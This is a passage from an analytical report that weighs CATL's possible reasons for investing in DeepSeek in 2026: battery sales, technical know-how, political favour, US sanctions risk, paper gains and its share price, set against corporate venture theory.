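| 80 percent of power from solar alone | 11.2 | 918 | 5 |

The Zhongjin row is probably the most realistic for a site that uses a lot of local wind and solar power, because it is based on what an operator in the same city has built. The solar row is an extreme case, since Ulanqab has plenty of wind and a grid connection. Cheap electricity also weakens the case for large batteries. Data centres in Ulanqab pay around 0.36 yuan per kilowatt-hour, which makes a gap of 0.5 yuan between peak and off-peak prices less likely. With a gap of 0.2 yuan, a two-hour battery would take about seven years to pay for itself.

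Even with four hours of storage, DeepSeek would have to build 15 gigawatts of data centres before CATL earned back its first investment. That is a fifth of the capacity that CITIC Securities expects China to add in five years. It would cost about 2.5 trillion yuan, and DeepSeek has raised enough to build one gigawatt.

Even if CATL made twice its usual profit per kilowatt-hour from data-centre customers, the target would still be about 30 gigawatt-hours. Other adjustments would raise it. CATL has about 30 percent of the world storage market and might well have won DeepSeek's order without investing, so only part of the profit counts as a return on the stake. Its factories are also running near capacity, so a battery sold to DeepSeek might replace a sale to another customer.

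Sales of Zhongheng's HVDC equipment would not change the result either, because Zhongheng's profits are small and CATL has a claim on less than half of them.

This calculation is unfair to CATL in treating the 5 billion yuan as spent. CATL and its funds still own the stake and may eventually sell it for more than they paid. The orders would then only have to cover the cost of tying up the money. At an assumed 3 percent a year, that cost is 150 million yuan annually, or 750 million over the reported five-year lock-up. To make that much, CATL would have to sell 9 gigawatt-hours of batteries, still more than two one-gigawatt sites with four hours of storage each would need.

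Orders could therefore be a useful extra for CATL, but only if the stake holds its value. The profit on a four-hour order equals less than 7 percent of the June investment, so a 7 percent fall in DeepSeek's valuation would cancel it out.

CATL has easier ways to sell this many batteries. Its April agreement with HyperStrong covers 60 gigawatt-hours, almost exactly what it would need to sell at the same margin to earn back the June investment. 中财网's *英伟达800VDC V2发布 叠加宁德3GWh海外大单* (2026) reports that in August CATL signed a 3-gigawatt-hour contract with a power company owned by the investment firm KKR, for projects in Britain, Greece and Chile. That contract is more than twice the size of the order in the Zhongjin row, and the report mentions no CATL investment in the buyer.

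### Early knowledge of what AI developers need

A more modest argument, which Hamlin suggests, is that DeepSeek could help CATL understand the data-centre market better. This would not require DeepSeek to buy anything. 刘 makes a similar point about CATL's investments outside cars, arguing that each new use of batteries has its own power needs and safety standards, and that a company that learns them early has a better chance of designing the next product.

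This knowledge could be valuable because AI equipment changes faster than power equipment. Wang Gang, the head of the cloud computing association, told 殷 that chips can fall a generation behind in two or three years, while energy investors plan in decades. A battery maker designing a product for 2030 has to guess how much power future cabinets will draw, at what voltage and how unevenly. DeepSeek's engineers could improve those guesses, particularly for Huawei's chips, because DeepSeek's cluster would be one of the largest known to use them. Zhipu also plans to fill its gigawatt site with Chinese chips.

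Better products could earn CATL much more than DeepSeek's own orders. If AI data centres buy 300 gigawatt-hours of storage in 2030, in line with one industry forecast, each percentage point of market share would be worth 3 gigawatt-hours, or about 250 million yuan of profit a year. Two extra points would earn back the June investment in roughly ten years, or about thirty if the market reaches only 100 gigawatt-hours.

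However, CATL can get much of this knowledge elsewhere. Buyers normally tell potential suppliers what load their equipment has to handle. CATL has worked with SenseTime in Shanghai, and a CATL affiliate is the largest shareholder in VNET. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) estimates that VNET's Ulanqab campus already uses an earlier generation of Huawei's chips. The reported terms of the DeepSeek stake give investors financial information but no right to technical data. DeepSeek's engineers could choose to share that data, but they could share it just as easily with a supplier that owned no shares.

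The timing of the June investment does fit this explanation. DeepSeek was hiring data-centre designers that month and wants its first halls running by the end of 2027 or soon after, so it has to choose the voltage and the amount of battery storage well before then. CATL's engineers would learn the most and have the best chance of influencing the design if DeepSeek consulted them before it decided.

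## What CATL could gain in technology and in favour with Beijing

CATL could also gain from its investment without selling DeepSeek any batteries. In her June column for Reuters Breakingviews, Hamlin wrote that DeepSeek might help CATL with its own research and manufacturing, because CATL uses AI to speed up research into battery materials and to run smart factories. She added that backing DeepSeek would please Beijing.

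### AI in CATL's laboratories and factories

A battery cell has two electrodes and an electrolyte, usually a liquid, that carries lithium ions between them. Researchers improve cells by changing these materials, but there are far more possible recipes than anyone can test. They can calculate from physics how a material will behave, but an accurate calculation for one candidate may take hours or days of computer time. An AI model trained on many such results can estimate the result for a new candidate almost instantly. Researchers use these estimates to discard most candidates before they run full calculations on the rest or make them.

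Those are specialised models that work with atoms and energies. DeepSeek is known for language models, which CATL could use to search papers and patents or write code for its simulations.

电动知家 claimed in July that simulating cathode and electrolyte recipes with a large model could cut the development time of new materials by more than 40 percent. It gave no source, and simulation alone would be unlikely to save that much, because testing is slow. If one charge and discharge takes two hours, 2,000 cycles take more than five months. If researchers spent one year of a three-year project choosing a recipe and two years building and testing cells, using a model to choose the recipe instantly would save only a third of the time. To save 40 percent, CATL would also have to shorten the tests, for example by predicting a cell's lifetime from its first few hundred cycles.

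AI has produced more concrete results in CATL's factories. In 2021 the World Economic Forum put the company's Ningde plant on its list of advanced factories and credited AI and data analysis with a 75 percent rise in labour productivity and a 10 percent cut in yearly energy use. The plant was making a cell every 1.7 seconds, with about one defect per billion. CATL did this without models from DeepSeek, which Liang founded two years later. Much factory AI inspects parts with cameras or adjusts machine settings, and a language model is not the obvious tool for either job.

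Still, better technology could be worth more to CATL than DeepSeek's orders, because a small improvement can apply to everything the company makes. CATL's revenue and profit in the third quarter of 2026 imply costs of about 144 billion yuan for the quarter, or 576 billion a year. At the 3 percent cost of money assumed earlier, holding the group's 15-billion-yuan stake costs 450 million a year, which DeepSeek would cover by lowering CATL's costs by only 0.08 percent. However, only savings that CATL would have missed without the stake count towards that amount.

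### Galbot and Shendu Zhikong

CATL has also invested in AI companies whose products are closer to factory work. In June 2025 CATL and Puquan Capital led a 1.1-billion-yuan funding round for Galbot, a Chinese company that makes AI-controlled robots. 刘 writes that this was CATL's first direct strategic investment in such robots, meant to benefit its own business as well as earn a return.

Robots could work on CATL's production lines, and they also need batteries. The battery sales would be small at first. If each robot carries 2 kilowatt-hours, a million of them would need 2 gigawatt-hours and bring CATL about 164 million yuan at its recent margin. Galbot may also find it hard to sell in America. Chan (2026) reports in *DeepSeek fires back at U.S. federal agency ban* that the US communications regulator announced a ban this year on imports of new foreign-made humanoid robots. CATL is therefore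 more likely to benefit from robots that save labour in its own factories than from selling batteries for them.

In August 2026 a registry entry showed that CATL had become a shareholder in Shendu Zhikong (深度智控), a company founded in Nanjing in 2018. It develops control systems for buildings and connected devices, according to Securities Times's *宁德时代入股物理AI公司深度智控* (2026), which calls it a "physical AI" company, a term for businesses whose AI operates equipment. CATL invested through Wending, the wholly owned subsidiary that also holds part of its first DeepSeek stake.

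CATL could use such control systems itself. Moisture damages battery materials, so manufacturers assemble cells in very dry rooms, and drying the air takes a lot of electricity. Better control could lower CATL's electricity bill. Cooling data centres also takes a lot of electricity, so Shendu Zhikong might be useful to VNET too.

Both companies make products that a factory owner would normally have to buy. DeepSeek gives its main product away.

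### The open-weight objection

CATL can use DeepSeek's models without owning shares in the company. Anyone may download them, and Chan notes that they are mostly free to use. CATL can run them on its own servers to keep its recipes secret, and can train them further on its own data. Rival battery makers can do the same, so the models alone give CATL no lead.

Paying DeepSeek to run the models is cheap too. Its September model costs 4 yuan per million tokens off-peak, so the 450 million yuan annual cost of holding the stake would buy 112.5 trillion tokens. If CATL shared them among 20,000 researchers, each could generate about 15 million tokens a day, far more than anyone could read.

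The objection would be weaker if DeepSeek stopped publishing its best models. There are some hints that Chinese developers could start to publish less. The US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) reported in November that they had begun to make money from the open-weight models they had spread worldwide. In October Beijing proposed restricting exports of certain advanced models. But developers usually sell access to models they don't publish, and an export rule would not stop CATL's laboratories in China from buying that access.

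### What a shareholder could get that a user could not

DeepSeek's engineers are much harder to get access to than its models. The engineers could help CATL train a model on its battery test records or adapt an unreleased model for its researchers. CATL may have wanted this kind of cooperation, as most industrial investors in the second round reportedly did.

However, none of the accounts of the two rounds mentions a joint research agreement between CATL and DeepSeek or any right for investors to use engineers' time.

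DeepSeek has few engineers to lend. Its V4 report had fewer than 300 authors, and lending ten people to each of eight industrial shareholders would take more than a quarter of a team that size.

He might agree if the work also improved DeepSeek's models. Battery research would suit that purpose because a laboratory can check whether a model's prediction was right. CATL also has test data that DeepSeek cannot find on the internet, and this data could help DeepSeek make its models better at science.

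CATL would have to decide how much of that data to share. Its recipes are trade secrets, and another DeepSeek shareholder, the carmaker Geely, develops its own batteries. A contract could protect the data and set the number of engineers on the project. CATL's work with SenseTime suggests it could sign such a contract without owning any DeepSeek shares.

A stake might make Liang more willing to start a joint project. But the appliance maker Midea and the phone maker vivo became shareholders for much less than CATL spent. If shares do bring access to DeepSeek's engineers, a small holding may be enough, so CATL would have had little technological reason to invest another 10 billion yuan in the autumn.

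### DeepSeek's standing in Beijing

When Hamlin made her political argument, the national AI fund was discussing an investment in DeepSeek. She took this as a sign that policymakers consider DeepSeek highly strategic and would welcome money from CATL and Tencent.

There is good evidence that Beijing values DeepSeek. The fund invested on better terms than CATL got, and state investors supplied about 27 percent of the money in the second round. In October, after the United States announced that it had banned DeepSeek's products from federal civilian agencies, China's commerce ministry called the ban discriminatory, urged Washington to withdraw it and promised "all necessary measures" against any action that materially harmed Chinese interests. Ministries defend many Chinese companies in such terms, so the state's investment is stronger evidence.

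Officials may not give CATL much credit, though. Liang had enough willing investors in both rounds that someone else would probably have supplied the money if CATL had not. Officials might still have preferred a large Chinese manufacturer to an investment fund with less familiar backers, but Hamlin cites none who said so.

Beijing has also disapproved of companies that invest too widely. In 2021, as Hamlin recalls, it warned technology groups against the "reckless expansion of capital". Tencent invested 37 billion dollars that year and about 11 billion in 2025. CATL has also invested widely, with direct stakes in more than 150 companies and indirect stakes in over 9,900 through subsidiaries and funds, according to business-registry data that 刘 cites. A large stake in DeepSeek could make this expansion look like a service to the country, or it could draw attention to how widely CATL invests.

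### What CATL could want from the government

CATL has plenty to gain from officials' goodwill, because policies such as computing-electricity coordination affect how many storage batteries it can sell, and its mines need permits.

One of those mines, Jianxiawo in Jiangxi province, contains the world's largest proven deposit of lepidolite, a lithium ore. Securities Times reports that its design capacity is about 100,000 tonnes of lithium carbonate a year. At 0.6 kilograms per kilowatt-hour, that would be enough for 167 gigawatt-hours of batteries, or nearly two months of CATL's recent sales. The mine supplied 8 to 10 percent of China's output until August 2025, when its permit expired and work stopped.

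On 26 August 2026, about ten weeks after the first DeepSeek round closed, the environment bureau in the city of Yichun set back CATL's attempt to reopen the mine by withdrawing a public notice about the project's environmental report. Members of the public had raised doubts about the website on which CATL had published earlier notices. The bureau said it would publish a new notice after checking that the project met the requirements.

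Any goodwill CATL had earned in Beijing by then did not prevent this delay. But the case is only a weak test of that goodwill, because national leaders can think well of CATL without intervening in a local environmental procedure.

Comparing DeepSeek's investors with similar companies that didn't invest, to see whether the investors later received permits faster, would be more informative. Even that comparison would be hard to interpret, because CATL employs so many people that officials have reasons to help it whether or not it owns part of DeepSeek. Officials also seldom explain their favours, and some of the benefit might be inspections or fines that CATL never faced, which outsiders could not count.

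The CATL group put 15 billion yuan into DeepSeek over the two rounds, while the national AI fund itself put in about 2 billion. A company that only wanted to show support could have invested much less. The June purchase fits the political explanation better than the October one, because in June CATL was one of few industrial backers and its support was more conspicuous.

### CATL on the Pentagon's list

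A company can lose business in the United States because Beijing favours it, and CATL already had political problems there. In January 2025 the US Department of Defense added CATL and Tencent to its list of "Chinese military companies" (Zhou, 2025, *US adds Tencent, CATL to list of Chinese firms*). CATL was still on the list when the department updated it in June 2026.

The update appears in the Federal Register's *Notice of Availability of Designation of Chinese Military Companies* (2026). The department bases CATL's listing on its affiliation with China's industry ministry and with SASAC, the commission that oversees state-owned companies. It also accuses BYD, another Chinese battery maker, of contributing to "military-civil fusion", the Chinese policy of sharing technology between civilian industry and the armed forces. CATL's entry contains no such accusation and does not mention DeepSeek.

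The listing has limited direct effects. The Next Web's *Pentagon adds Alibaba, Baidu, BYD, and Unitree* reports that the 188 companies on the list face no immediate sanctions. However, the Pentagon has been barred from signing or renewing contracts with them since 30 June 2026, and a ban on indirect contracts takes effect a year later.

CATL sells mainly to civilian customers, who can decide for themselves whether its reputation matters. After pressure from members of Congress, the utility Duke Energy decided that it does. In early 2024, almost a year before the Pentagon listed CATL, Duke said it would remove the company's batteries from a Marine Corps base in North Carolina and phase them out of its civilian projects.

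Companies on the Pentagon's list also fear tougher sanctions and damage to their reputations, Liu (2026) reports in *Pentagon blacklist raises spectre of investment curbs for Chinese tech firms*. The law behind the list only requires the department to publish names, as the law firm DLA Piper (2026) explains. Under a separate sanctions programme, the US Treasury can bar Americans from buying a Chinese company's shares. Such a ban would probably hurt CATL more than losing Pentagon contracts, because it has many foreign shareholders.

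Investing in DeepSeek might make it harder for CATL to get off the Pentagon's list. The Pentagon objects to the company's ties to the Chinese state, and CATL has now put money into an AI developer alongside a state fund. But CATL was already on the list when it invested. Two state-owned companies on the list, China Mobile and China Telecom, also invested in DeepSeek.

### American measures against DeepSeek

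American officials accuse DeepSeek and other Chinese developers of large-scale distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers to extract its abilities. Beijing has dismissed the accusation, according to Chan. The House Homeland Security Committee's report found that much of the apparent progress of Chinese AI depends on abilities taken this way, and recommended penalizing those responsible.

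This dispute affects what CATL might learn from DeepSeek. If DeepSeek has relied heavily on American models and loses access to them, its own models may improve more slowly. CATL would then own part of a weaker developer, though its researchers could switch to another company's model.

Washington's other complaint is about security. On 24 July 2026, the Department of Homeland Security ordered federal civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and to remove those they had, though the order became public only on 19 October. The department objected that DeepSeek keeps servers in China and that the Chinese authorities might obtain sensitive American data.

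The order also covers DeepSeek's "affiliated entities" and other companies' products developed with DeepSeek's technology, according to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026). American procurement rules generally treat two companies as affiliates if one can control the other or a third party controls both. CATL is unlikely to be an affiliate under that definition, since it owns less than 3 percent of DeepSeek and has no votes.

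The rule on other companies' products could matter more. If CATL used a DeepSeek model to develop the software that manages its storage systems, federal civilian agencies might have to avoid those systems. A manufacturer that downloaded the same model and owned no DeepSeek shares would face the same problem. CATL can avoid this problem by keeping DeepSeek's technology out of products for the American market, but it would then benefit less from any technical cooperation.

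The order did not visibly deter the second round's investors. Three days after it became public, Cheng still named Tencent and CATL as backers. They had probably agreed to invest before they knew about the order, since DeepSeek had signed term sheets by early October, but the funds connected with CATL still appeared on the register in November.

No American official appears to have commented publicly on CATL's stake. For now, tariffs and tax-credit rules are a much bigger obstacle to its American sales. The investment could still cause trouble with customers like Duke, because politicians who already object to Chinese batteries can now also object that CATL helps finance DeepSeek.

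## Whether CATL invested for a financial return or for its own share price

The CATL group's first investment in DeepSeek gained more than 40 percent in value within about four months. This gain is the easiest benefit of the deal to measure so far, but it exists only on paper, and CATL may have to wait until 2031 to collect it.

### The paper gain

In June the group paid about 5 billion yuan at a price that valued DeepSeek at about 351 billion. The price of each share then rose by about 42 percent in the second round, which valued the company at 500 billion before the new cash. The reported valuation of 615.5 billion is 75 percent above the June figure because it includes that cash.

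Calculating from the diluted stake gives the same answer. The registry figures imply a valuation of 605 billion yuan, so the group's first stake, now 1.17 percent, is worth 7.1 billion yuan, a gain of 2.1 billion.

The gain depends on the June valuation. 金融界's *消息称DeepSeek拟登陆科创板，聘请中信证券筹备IPO* (2026) puts it at nearly 400 billion yuan, which would cut the gain to about 25 percent. But the state AI fund paid about 980 million yuan for its 0.28 percent stake, which implies a valuation of 350 billion yuan, in line with Korrun's filing.

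Existing investors gain on paper when a new round sets a higher price, and two of them, Tencent and the CATL group, supplied nearly a fifth of the second round. However, China Mobile paid the same price and had no earlier stake that would rise in value.

A gain of 2.1 billion yuan is more than six times the profit CATL could expect from equipping a one-gigawatt data centre with four hours of storage. If CATL compared these two returns in June, a rise in DeepSeek's value was the better reason to invest.

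### Whose money went into the second round

Much of the 15 billion yuan that the press attributes to CATL came from other investors. On 15 September CATL announced it was joining two new investment funds, both of which later appeared among DeepSeek's investors.

CATL's subsidiary Wending committed 1.12 billion yuan for 19.4 percent of the larger fund, Xiamen Shidai Yiyuan, according to 智通财经's *宁德时代(03750)附属拟参与投资厦门时代怡远创业投资基金合伙企业(有限合伙)* (2026). The whole fund is therefore about 5.8 billion yuan. The only other partners were Xiamen Puquan, which manages the fund, and Xiamen Ruiting, through which Zeng Yuqun holds his CATL shares. If the manager put in only a token amount, as it did in the second fund, Zeng's company supplied about four fifths of the money.

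Outsiders committed most of the money in the second fund, Xiamen Shidai Shenyuan. CATL's *关于参与投资厦门时代深远创业投资基金合伙企业（有限合伙）的公告* (2026) shows that a CATL affiliate committed 500 million of the fund's 4.9 billion yuan. The data-centre operator Range Intelligent and an investment arm of Zijin Mining each committed 1 billion yuan.

The table applies these proportions to what each vehicle probably paid for its DeepSeek stake, in billions of yuan.

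| Vehicle | Total | From CATL | From others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wending (June) | 3.5 | 3.5 | 0 |
| Puquan Capital (June) | 1.5 | unknown | unknown |
| Shidai Yiyuan | 5.1 | 1.0 | 4.1, nearly all from Zeng's company |
| Shidai Shenyuan | 4.6 | 0.5 | 4.2 |
| Shidai Zeyuan | 0.2 | unknown | unknown |

Based on these figures, CATL has spent between 5 and 6.7 billion yuan on DeepSeek. 金融界 relays an account that CATL and its chairman together put 10 billion yuan into the second round, but this also leaves out the outside partners.

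This makes CATL's second purchase look much less bold. Wending held almost exactly 1 percent of DeepSeek after June, and CATL needed to invest about 1.05 billion yuan in the second round to keep that percentage. It invested about 1.5 billion, so most of its spending went toward avoiding dilution. Zeng and the outside partners supplied most of the other money in the round.

Those partners don't sell batteries. Range Intelligent might want DeepSeek as a tenant, but a mining company's investment arm most likely wants a profit. Zeng would benefit from battery orders only through his CATL shares, so he probably also expected DeepSeek's value to rise.

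CATL also stands to earn money from managing other people's investments. A wholly owned subsidiary holds 45 percent of the fund manager Xiamen Puquan, and fund managers usually collect fees and a share of any profit.

The Yiyuan announcement comes closest to an official statement of motive. 智通财经 reports that CATL wanted to expand in fields including AI, find opportunities for business cooperation and obtain "reasonable" investment returns. Companies often describe their funds this way, and these aims were stated for the fund as a whole. But the DeepSeek purchase would have taken almost nine tenths of the fund's committed capital, so the aims presumably apply to that purchase too.

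### A listing in Shanghai and the lock-up

DeepSeek is preparing to sell shares on the STAR Market, the Shanghai exchange's board for technology companies. On 9 September Reuters reported that DeepSeek had hired CITIC Securities, whose staff had begun examining the company, according to 金融界's *DeepSeek据报筹备科创板IPO，中信已入场尽调* (2026). The two had not yet signed the formal agreement for CITIC to coach DeepSeek for listing. This coaching normally takes at least three months.

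第一财经's *DeepSeek千亿融资落地？31家出资方浮出水面* (2026) reports market talk that DeepSeek plans to file its prospectus at the end of 2026 and list in 2027. In late September, DeepSeek appointed its first chief financial officer, Yan Wentao, a former partner at the investment firm Hillhouse Venture. CITIC also invested in the second round, so it has a financial stake in a successful listing.

If DeepSeek listed in 2027, CATL could not sell its shares that year. Chinese rules bar investors who buy shares in the twelve months before a company files to list from selling them for three years, which for the June purchase would end in 2029. The reported five-year lock-up lasts longer, until mid-2031, so CATL's stake would have a market price for about four years before CATL could sell it.

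A listing would still make the stake easier to sell in 2031, because CATL would not have to find a private buyer. But the other investors in the first partnership could sell from the same date. Together they own about 5.9 percent of DeepSeek, worth about 35 billion yuan at the second-round price. If many of them sold at once, they would push the price down.

### What a good return would require

Hamlin wrote in June that the financial return "may be modest", because Liang prefers to run DeepSeek like a laboratory and plays down its earning potential. She also thought that AI agents, which carry out tasks for their users, had taken attention away from the cheap chat models that made DeepSeek famous.

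Liang has said that he was in no hurry to list DeepSeek and did not see listing as its purpose. Hiring a broker and a finance chief suggests that he now wants to list sooner. He also has 20 billion yuan of his own in the June round, so he has reason to care what the shares are worth. But he can wait longer than his investors, and they can't vote against him if he spends on research that earns nothing for years.

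If CATL wants a return of 15 percent a year, a modest target for an investment in a young company that loses money, its stakes have to double in value over five years. DeepSeek's share price has to rise only another 41 percent by mid-2031 for the June stake to reach that target. For the second-round stake, the price has to double from a higher starting point.

For that to happen, DeepSeek would have to be worth about 1.2 trillion yuan, excluding any further money it raises. If investors in 2031 pay ten times annual sales, it would need sales of 120 billion yuan a year. In September, Liang described a pace of about 6.7 billion yuan a year, so sales would have to grow roughly 18-fold. AI companies have grown that fast, but DeepSeek's investors are paying for the growth before it happens.

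Buying back more of its own shares would have been a safer use of CATL's money. It began a buyback in July and had paid an average of 301.8 yuan a share by the end of September, according to 魏's *不到半年股价腰斩，宁德时代单季净利率创近两年新低* (2026). At that price, 100 yuan of CATL shares represented about 6 yuan of yearly profit, while DeepSeek was losing money. Investing in DeepSeek for the return made sense only if CATL expected it to grow very fast.

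### The outlay beside CATL's profit

CATL could easily afford to lose its investment. It made a net profit of 64.5 billion yuan in the first nine months of 2026. At its third-quarter rate of about 230 million yuan a day, it would take about three weeks to earn the 5 billion it has certainly spent on DeepSeek, and about nine weeks to earn the group's full 15 billion.

Investments are already a sizeable source of profit for CATL. 刘 reports that they brought in 6.15 billion yuan in the first half of 2026, more than twice as much as a year earlier and equal to 11 percent of pre-tax profit. Of that, 5.72 billion came from joint ventures and from associates, companies over which CATL has significant influence. CATL books its share of their profits as income, even when they pay out no cash.

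DeepSeek probably does not belong in that group because CATL has no votes there, so CATL would instead record changes in the stake's estimated value. Wending's share of the paper gain is about 1.5 billion yuan, or a quarter of the half-year's investment income, which is large for a single holding. But CATL's DeepSeek purchases are small compared with the 70.3 billion yuan at which it carries its long-term equity investments.

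### The argument about an AI story

On 23 October 字母榜 argued instead that Liang was helping Zeng by taking his money. Investors had begun to doubt CATL's growth, it said, and they like AI companies. DeepSeek turns away most people who want to invest, so accepting CATL twice amounts to an endorsement and gives CATL an AI story to tell. The article concluded that a new story can sometimes restore confidence better than a share buyback.

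The incentive would be large if this worked. 证券时报's *宁德时代，突遭重挫，A、H股大跌超10%，最新回应来了* (2026) puts CATL's market value on 21 October at 1.1 trillion yuan. A lasting rise of 1.4 percent would add 15 billion yuan, as much as the whole group has put into DeepSeek.

Zeng would gain personally from a higher CATL share price through Xiamen Ruiting, which held 22.46 percent of the company in October 2025, according to 沈's broker note *宁德时代 (03750.HK)* (2025). If Xiamen Ruiting still holds about that much, a 1.7 percent rise in CATL's shares would be worth as much to it as everything it put into DeepSeek through the Yiyuan fund. CATL itself receives no cash when its shares rise, and it pays more for any shares it buys back.

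### The third-quarter results

On the evening of 20 October, CATL published the third-quarter results that worried investors. Revenue rose 58.6 percent to a record 165.2 billion yuan, but net profit rose only 14.5 percent, to 21.2 billion, after growing 48.5 percent in the first quarter and 36.5 percent in the second. Dow Jones' *CATL's Quarterly Profit Rose, But Margins Remain Under Pressure* (2026) reports the same third-quarter figures, citing the company. The profit growth rates also agree with CATL's nine-month totals for 2025 and 2026, which imply that first-half profit rose 42 percent.

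Gross margin, the share of revenue left after direct production costs, fell to 20.7 percent from 24.8 percent in the first quarter. 字母榜 estimated that profit per kilowatt-hour dropped by about a fifth from a year earlier. The next day CATL's mainland shares fell 12 percent to 227.9 yuan, about half their May peak.

Management blamed the mix of products and two tax changes. CATL shipped some storage batteries under old contracts with low fixed prices. A consumption tax on batteries and a smaller tax refund on exports also cut into profit, and CATL said it was asking customers to share the cost. Analysts at the investment bank Jefferies also cited higher research spending and inventory write-downs.

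JPMorgan downgraded CATL's Hong Kong shares to neutral on 20 October, before the results came out, and cut its target price from 725 to 500 Hong Kong dollars. 金融界's *宁德时代大跌超7%创逾1年新低，遭小摩降评级* (2026) reports that the bank feared battery makers' profits were worsening faster than expected, as taxes and trade barriers increased and carmakers had little profit left to share. The bank thought CATL might suffer first but come out ahead in the end, and it kept its favourable rating on the mainland shares.

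Carmakers added to the pressure in September. Li Auto paid 2.65 billion yuan to become the second-largest shareholder in Sunwoda, another battery maker. Xiaomi presented its own battery, developed with CATL's competitors, and Xpeng's chairman said his company would take control of its battery supply.

A stake in DeepSeek does not address any of these problems. It might draw investors' attention to a different market, but CATL would still have to pay the taxes and keep its carmaker customers.

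### The comparison with Lenovo

字母榜 cites the computer maker Lenovo as an example of a successful AI story. Investors had long treated Lenovo as an assembler and valued it at only about ten times its yearly profit. Its market value then rose from around 110 billion Hong Kong dollars at the start of 2026 to a high of 460 billion on 18 September.

CATL now trades at about 12 times its profit, close to where Lenovo started, but Lenovo had AI products to sell. In the first quarter of Lenovo's 2026/27 financial year, its AI-related revenue grew 60 percent and reached 35 percent of total revenue. AI data centres probably buy less than 1 percent of CATL's batteries.

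CATL could follow Lenovo by selling far more storage to data centres. Its deals with Zhongheng and VNET are better suited to that than a stake in DeepSeek, and investors had known about both deals since the spring.

### Testing the argument by dates

The AI story can only have motivated the investment if CATL needed that story when it decided to invest. The table lists the main dates in 2026.

| Date | DeepSeek | CATL |
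|---|---|---|
| 7 May | | Mainland shares peak at 467 yuan |
| Mid-May | Liang's side sets up the first partnership | |
| 22 May | The Information reports that CATL plans to invest | |
| 3 June | Reuters reports 5 billion yuan from CATL | Hong Kong shares peak at 793 dollars |
| July | Second round begins | Buyback of 20 to 40 billion yuan begins |
| 9 September | Press reports that CATL is investing again | |
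| 15 September | | Announces the two funds |
| 6 October | Bloomberg names CATL as a main backer | |
| 20 October | | JPMorgan downgrade, then weak results |
| 21 October | | Mainland shares fall 12 percent |
| 22 October | Press reports that the second round is complete or nearly so | |

The June investment fails this test because CATL was arranging it when its shares were at or near a record, before the weak quarter began. The argument in 字母榜 is based on a loss of confidence that had not yet happened, though CATL could still have wanted an even higher share price.

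The second investment also came before the results. 智通财经 listed CATL among the returning investors on 9 September, and the funds followed within a week. China Money Network relayed Bloomberg's report on 6 October, two weeks before CATL published anything about the third quarter. CATL therefore did not invest in response to the fall of 21 October, although the news that the round was finishing came at a convenient time.

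The timing does not completely rule out a share-price motive, because managers see their company's figures before investors do. By mid-September the third quarter was almost over. Gross margin had already slipped in the second quarter, and the shares had been falling for months. Zeng could have foreseen that investors would react badly to the results in October and welcomed some good news to offset them. The publicity also cost CATL little, since the company supplied only about 1.5 billion of the 10 billion yuan that headlines credited to it and its chairman.

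CATL's behaviour does not fit the share-price explanation well. It published no announcement about DeepSeek. According to 魏, when management tried to reassure investors after the results, it talked about demand in 2027, storage sales abroad and its network of more than 2,500 battery-swapping stations for cars. His account of the briefing does not mention DeepSeek. If CATL had invested to lift its share price, it would surely have brought up DeepSeek that evening.

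CATL was also slow to buy back its own shares, the most direct way to support their price. By the end of September it had spent 3.3 billion yuan, about a sixth of the minimum it had announced.

### Whether the shares moved

CATL's Hong Kong shares reached their all-time high on 3 June, the day Reuters first reported its 5 billion yuan investment. The news may have helped, but the shares must already have been close to a record. The mainland shares, which make up most of the company, had peaked four weeks earlier. Any gain from the report did not last, since the Hong Kong shares had lost 54 percent by 21 October.

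Bloomberg's report on the second round appeared on 6 October, when mainland exchanges were closed for a public holiday. Ten days later CATL's shares stood at 281.79 yuan, below the average price the company had paid in its buyback. They then fell for several days in a row, as 红星资本局's *宁德时代盘中跌超10%，摩根大通下调H股评级，公司回应* (2026) reports, and most of that drop came after the results.

If the DeepSeek news lifted CATL's shares in October, the effect was too small or too brief to prevent a large fall. On 21 October alone, CATL lost more than 100 billion yuan of market value, about 50 times the group's paper gain on its first DeepSeek stake.

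## What other companies gain from stakes in model developers

CATL is one of many companies outside the investment business that own part of an AI developer. Tencent also holds shares in DeepSeek, as do a phone maker and an appliance maker. Microsoft and Nvidia agreed in 2025 to invest in Anthropic, an American developer, and got a promise of orders along with their shares. CATL has not announced a promise of orders from DeepSeek.

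### Why a supplier may accept a lower return

An investment firm makes money from a start-up only if the start-up's shares gain value. A company with its own products can also profit if the start-up's growth brings it sales. *A theory of strategic venture investing* (Hellmann, 2002) presents a mathematical model of such investors. The results depend on whether the start-up's product is a complement to the investor's own, so that growth in one raises demand for the other, or a substitute that takes the investor's customers.

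A start-up does best by taking money from a company whose product complements its own, because the start-up's success raises both the value of the company's stake and the company's own sales. If the products are mild substitutes, the founder should prefer an independent investment firm, because the company would lose some sales whenever the start-up did well. If they are strong substitutes, an independent firm should lead the round and the company should join as a passive investor. The model also explains why companies often pay more for shares than investment firms do.

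Suppose a developer raises 100 yuan from one investor and spends it all on a data centre. Ignoring the cost of waiting, an investment firm breaks even if its shares end up worth 100 yuan. A chip maker that invested the same amount might get 60 yuan back in orders, of which 30 is profit. If it would not have won those orders without investing, it breaks even with shares worth only 70 yuan.

A battery maker can recover much less of its investment through sales. Four hours of battery storage adds about 1.5 percent to the cost of a data centre, and CATL makes roughly 16 yuan of profit on every 100 yuan of storage it sells. If CATL invested 100 yuan in a developer that spent it all on a data centre, CATL would earn about 0.25 yuan from the batteries, so its shares in the developer would have to end up worth 99.75 yuan for it to break even.

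CATL could do somewhat better than this, because its group supplied only about a tenth of the money DeepSeek raised and might sell batteries for everything DeepSeek builds. If DeepSeek spent all of that money on data centres with four hours of storage, CATL would earn about 2.5 yuan for every 100 the group invested. CATL would still need nearly the same return on its shares as an investment firm would. It should therefore have been unwilling to pay much more than such a firm, and in June it appears to have paid the same price as Monolith.

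The extra profit also counts only if the investment causes it. Growth in AI computing raises demand for batteries, but CATL's money adds to that growth only if DeepSeek would otherwise have raised less. DeepSeek had other willing investors, so it would probably have built the same data centre without CATL.

A company can also use its money to influence what a start-up makes. *On the Strategic Use of Corporate Venture Financing for Securing Demand* (2002) models an investor that steers the start-up to make a product that fits better with the investor's own. The start-up then has less use for rival products, so the investor faces weaker competition and can count on the start-up's orders. In CATL's case, this would mean DeepSeek designing a power system that worked best with CATL's batteries.

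### What such investors usually get

Masulis and Nahata (2013), in *Financial Contracting with Strategic Investors*, tested some of Hellmann's predictions on American start-ups that had corporate investors and later went public. They used a directory of technology companies and the start-ups' listing documents to classify each investor's parent company as a maker of complementary or competing products. They found that 45 percent of the corporate investors were potential competitors.

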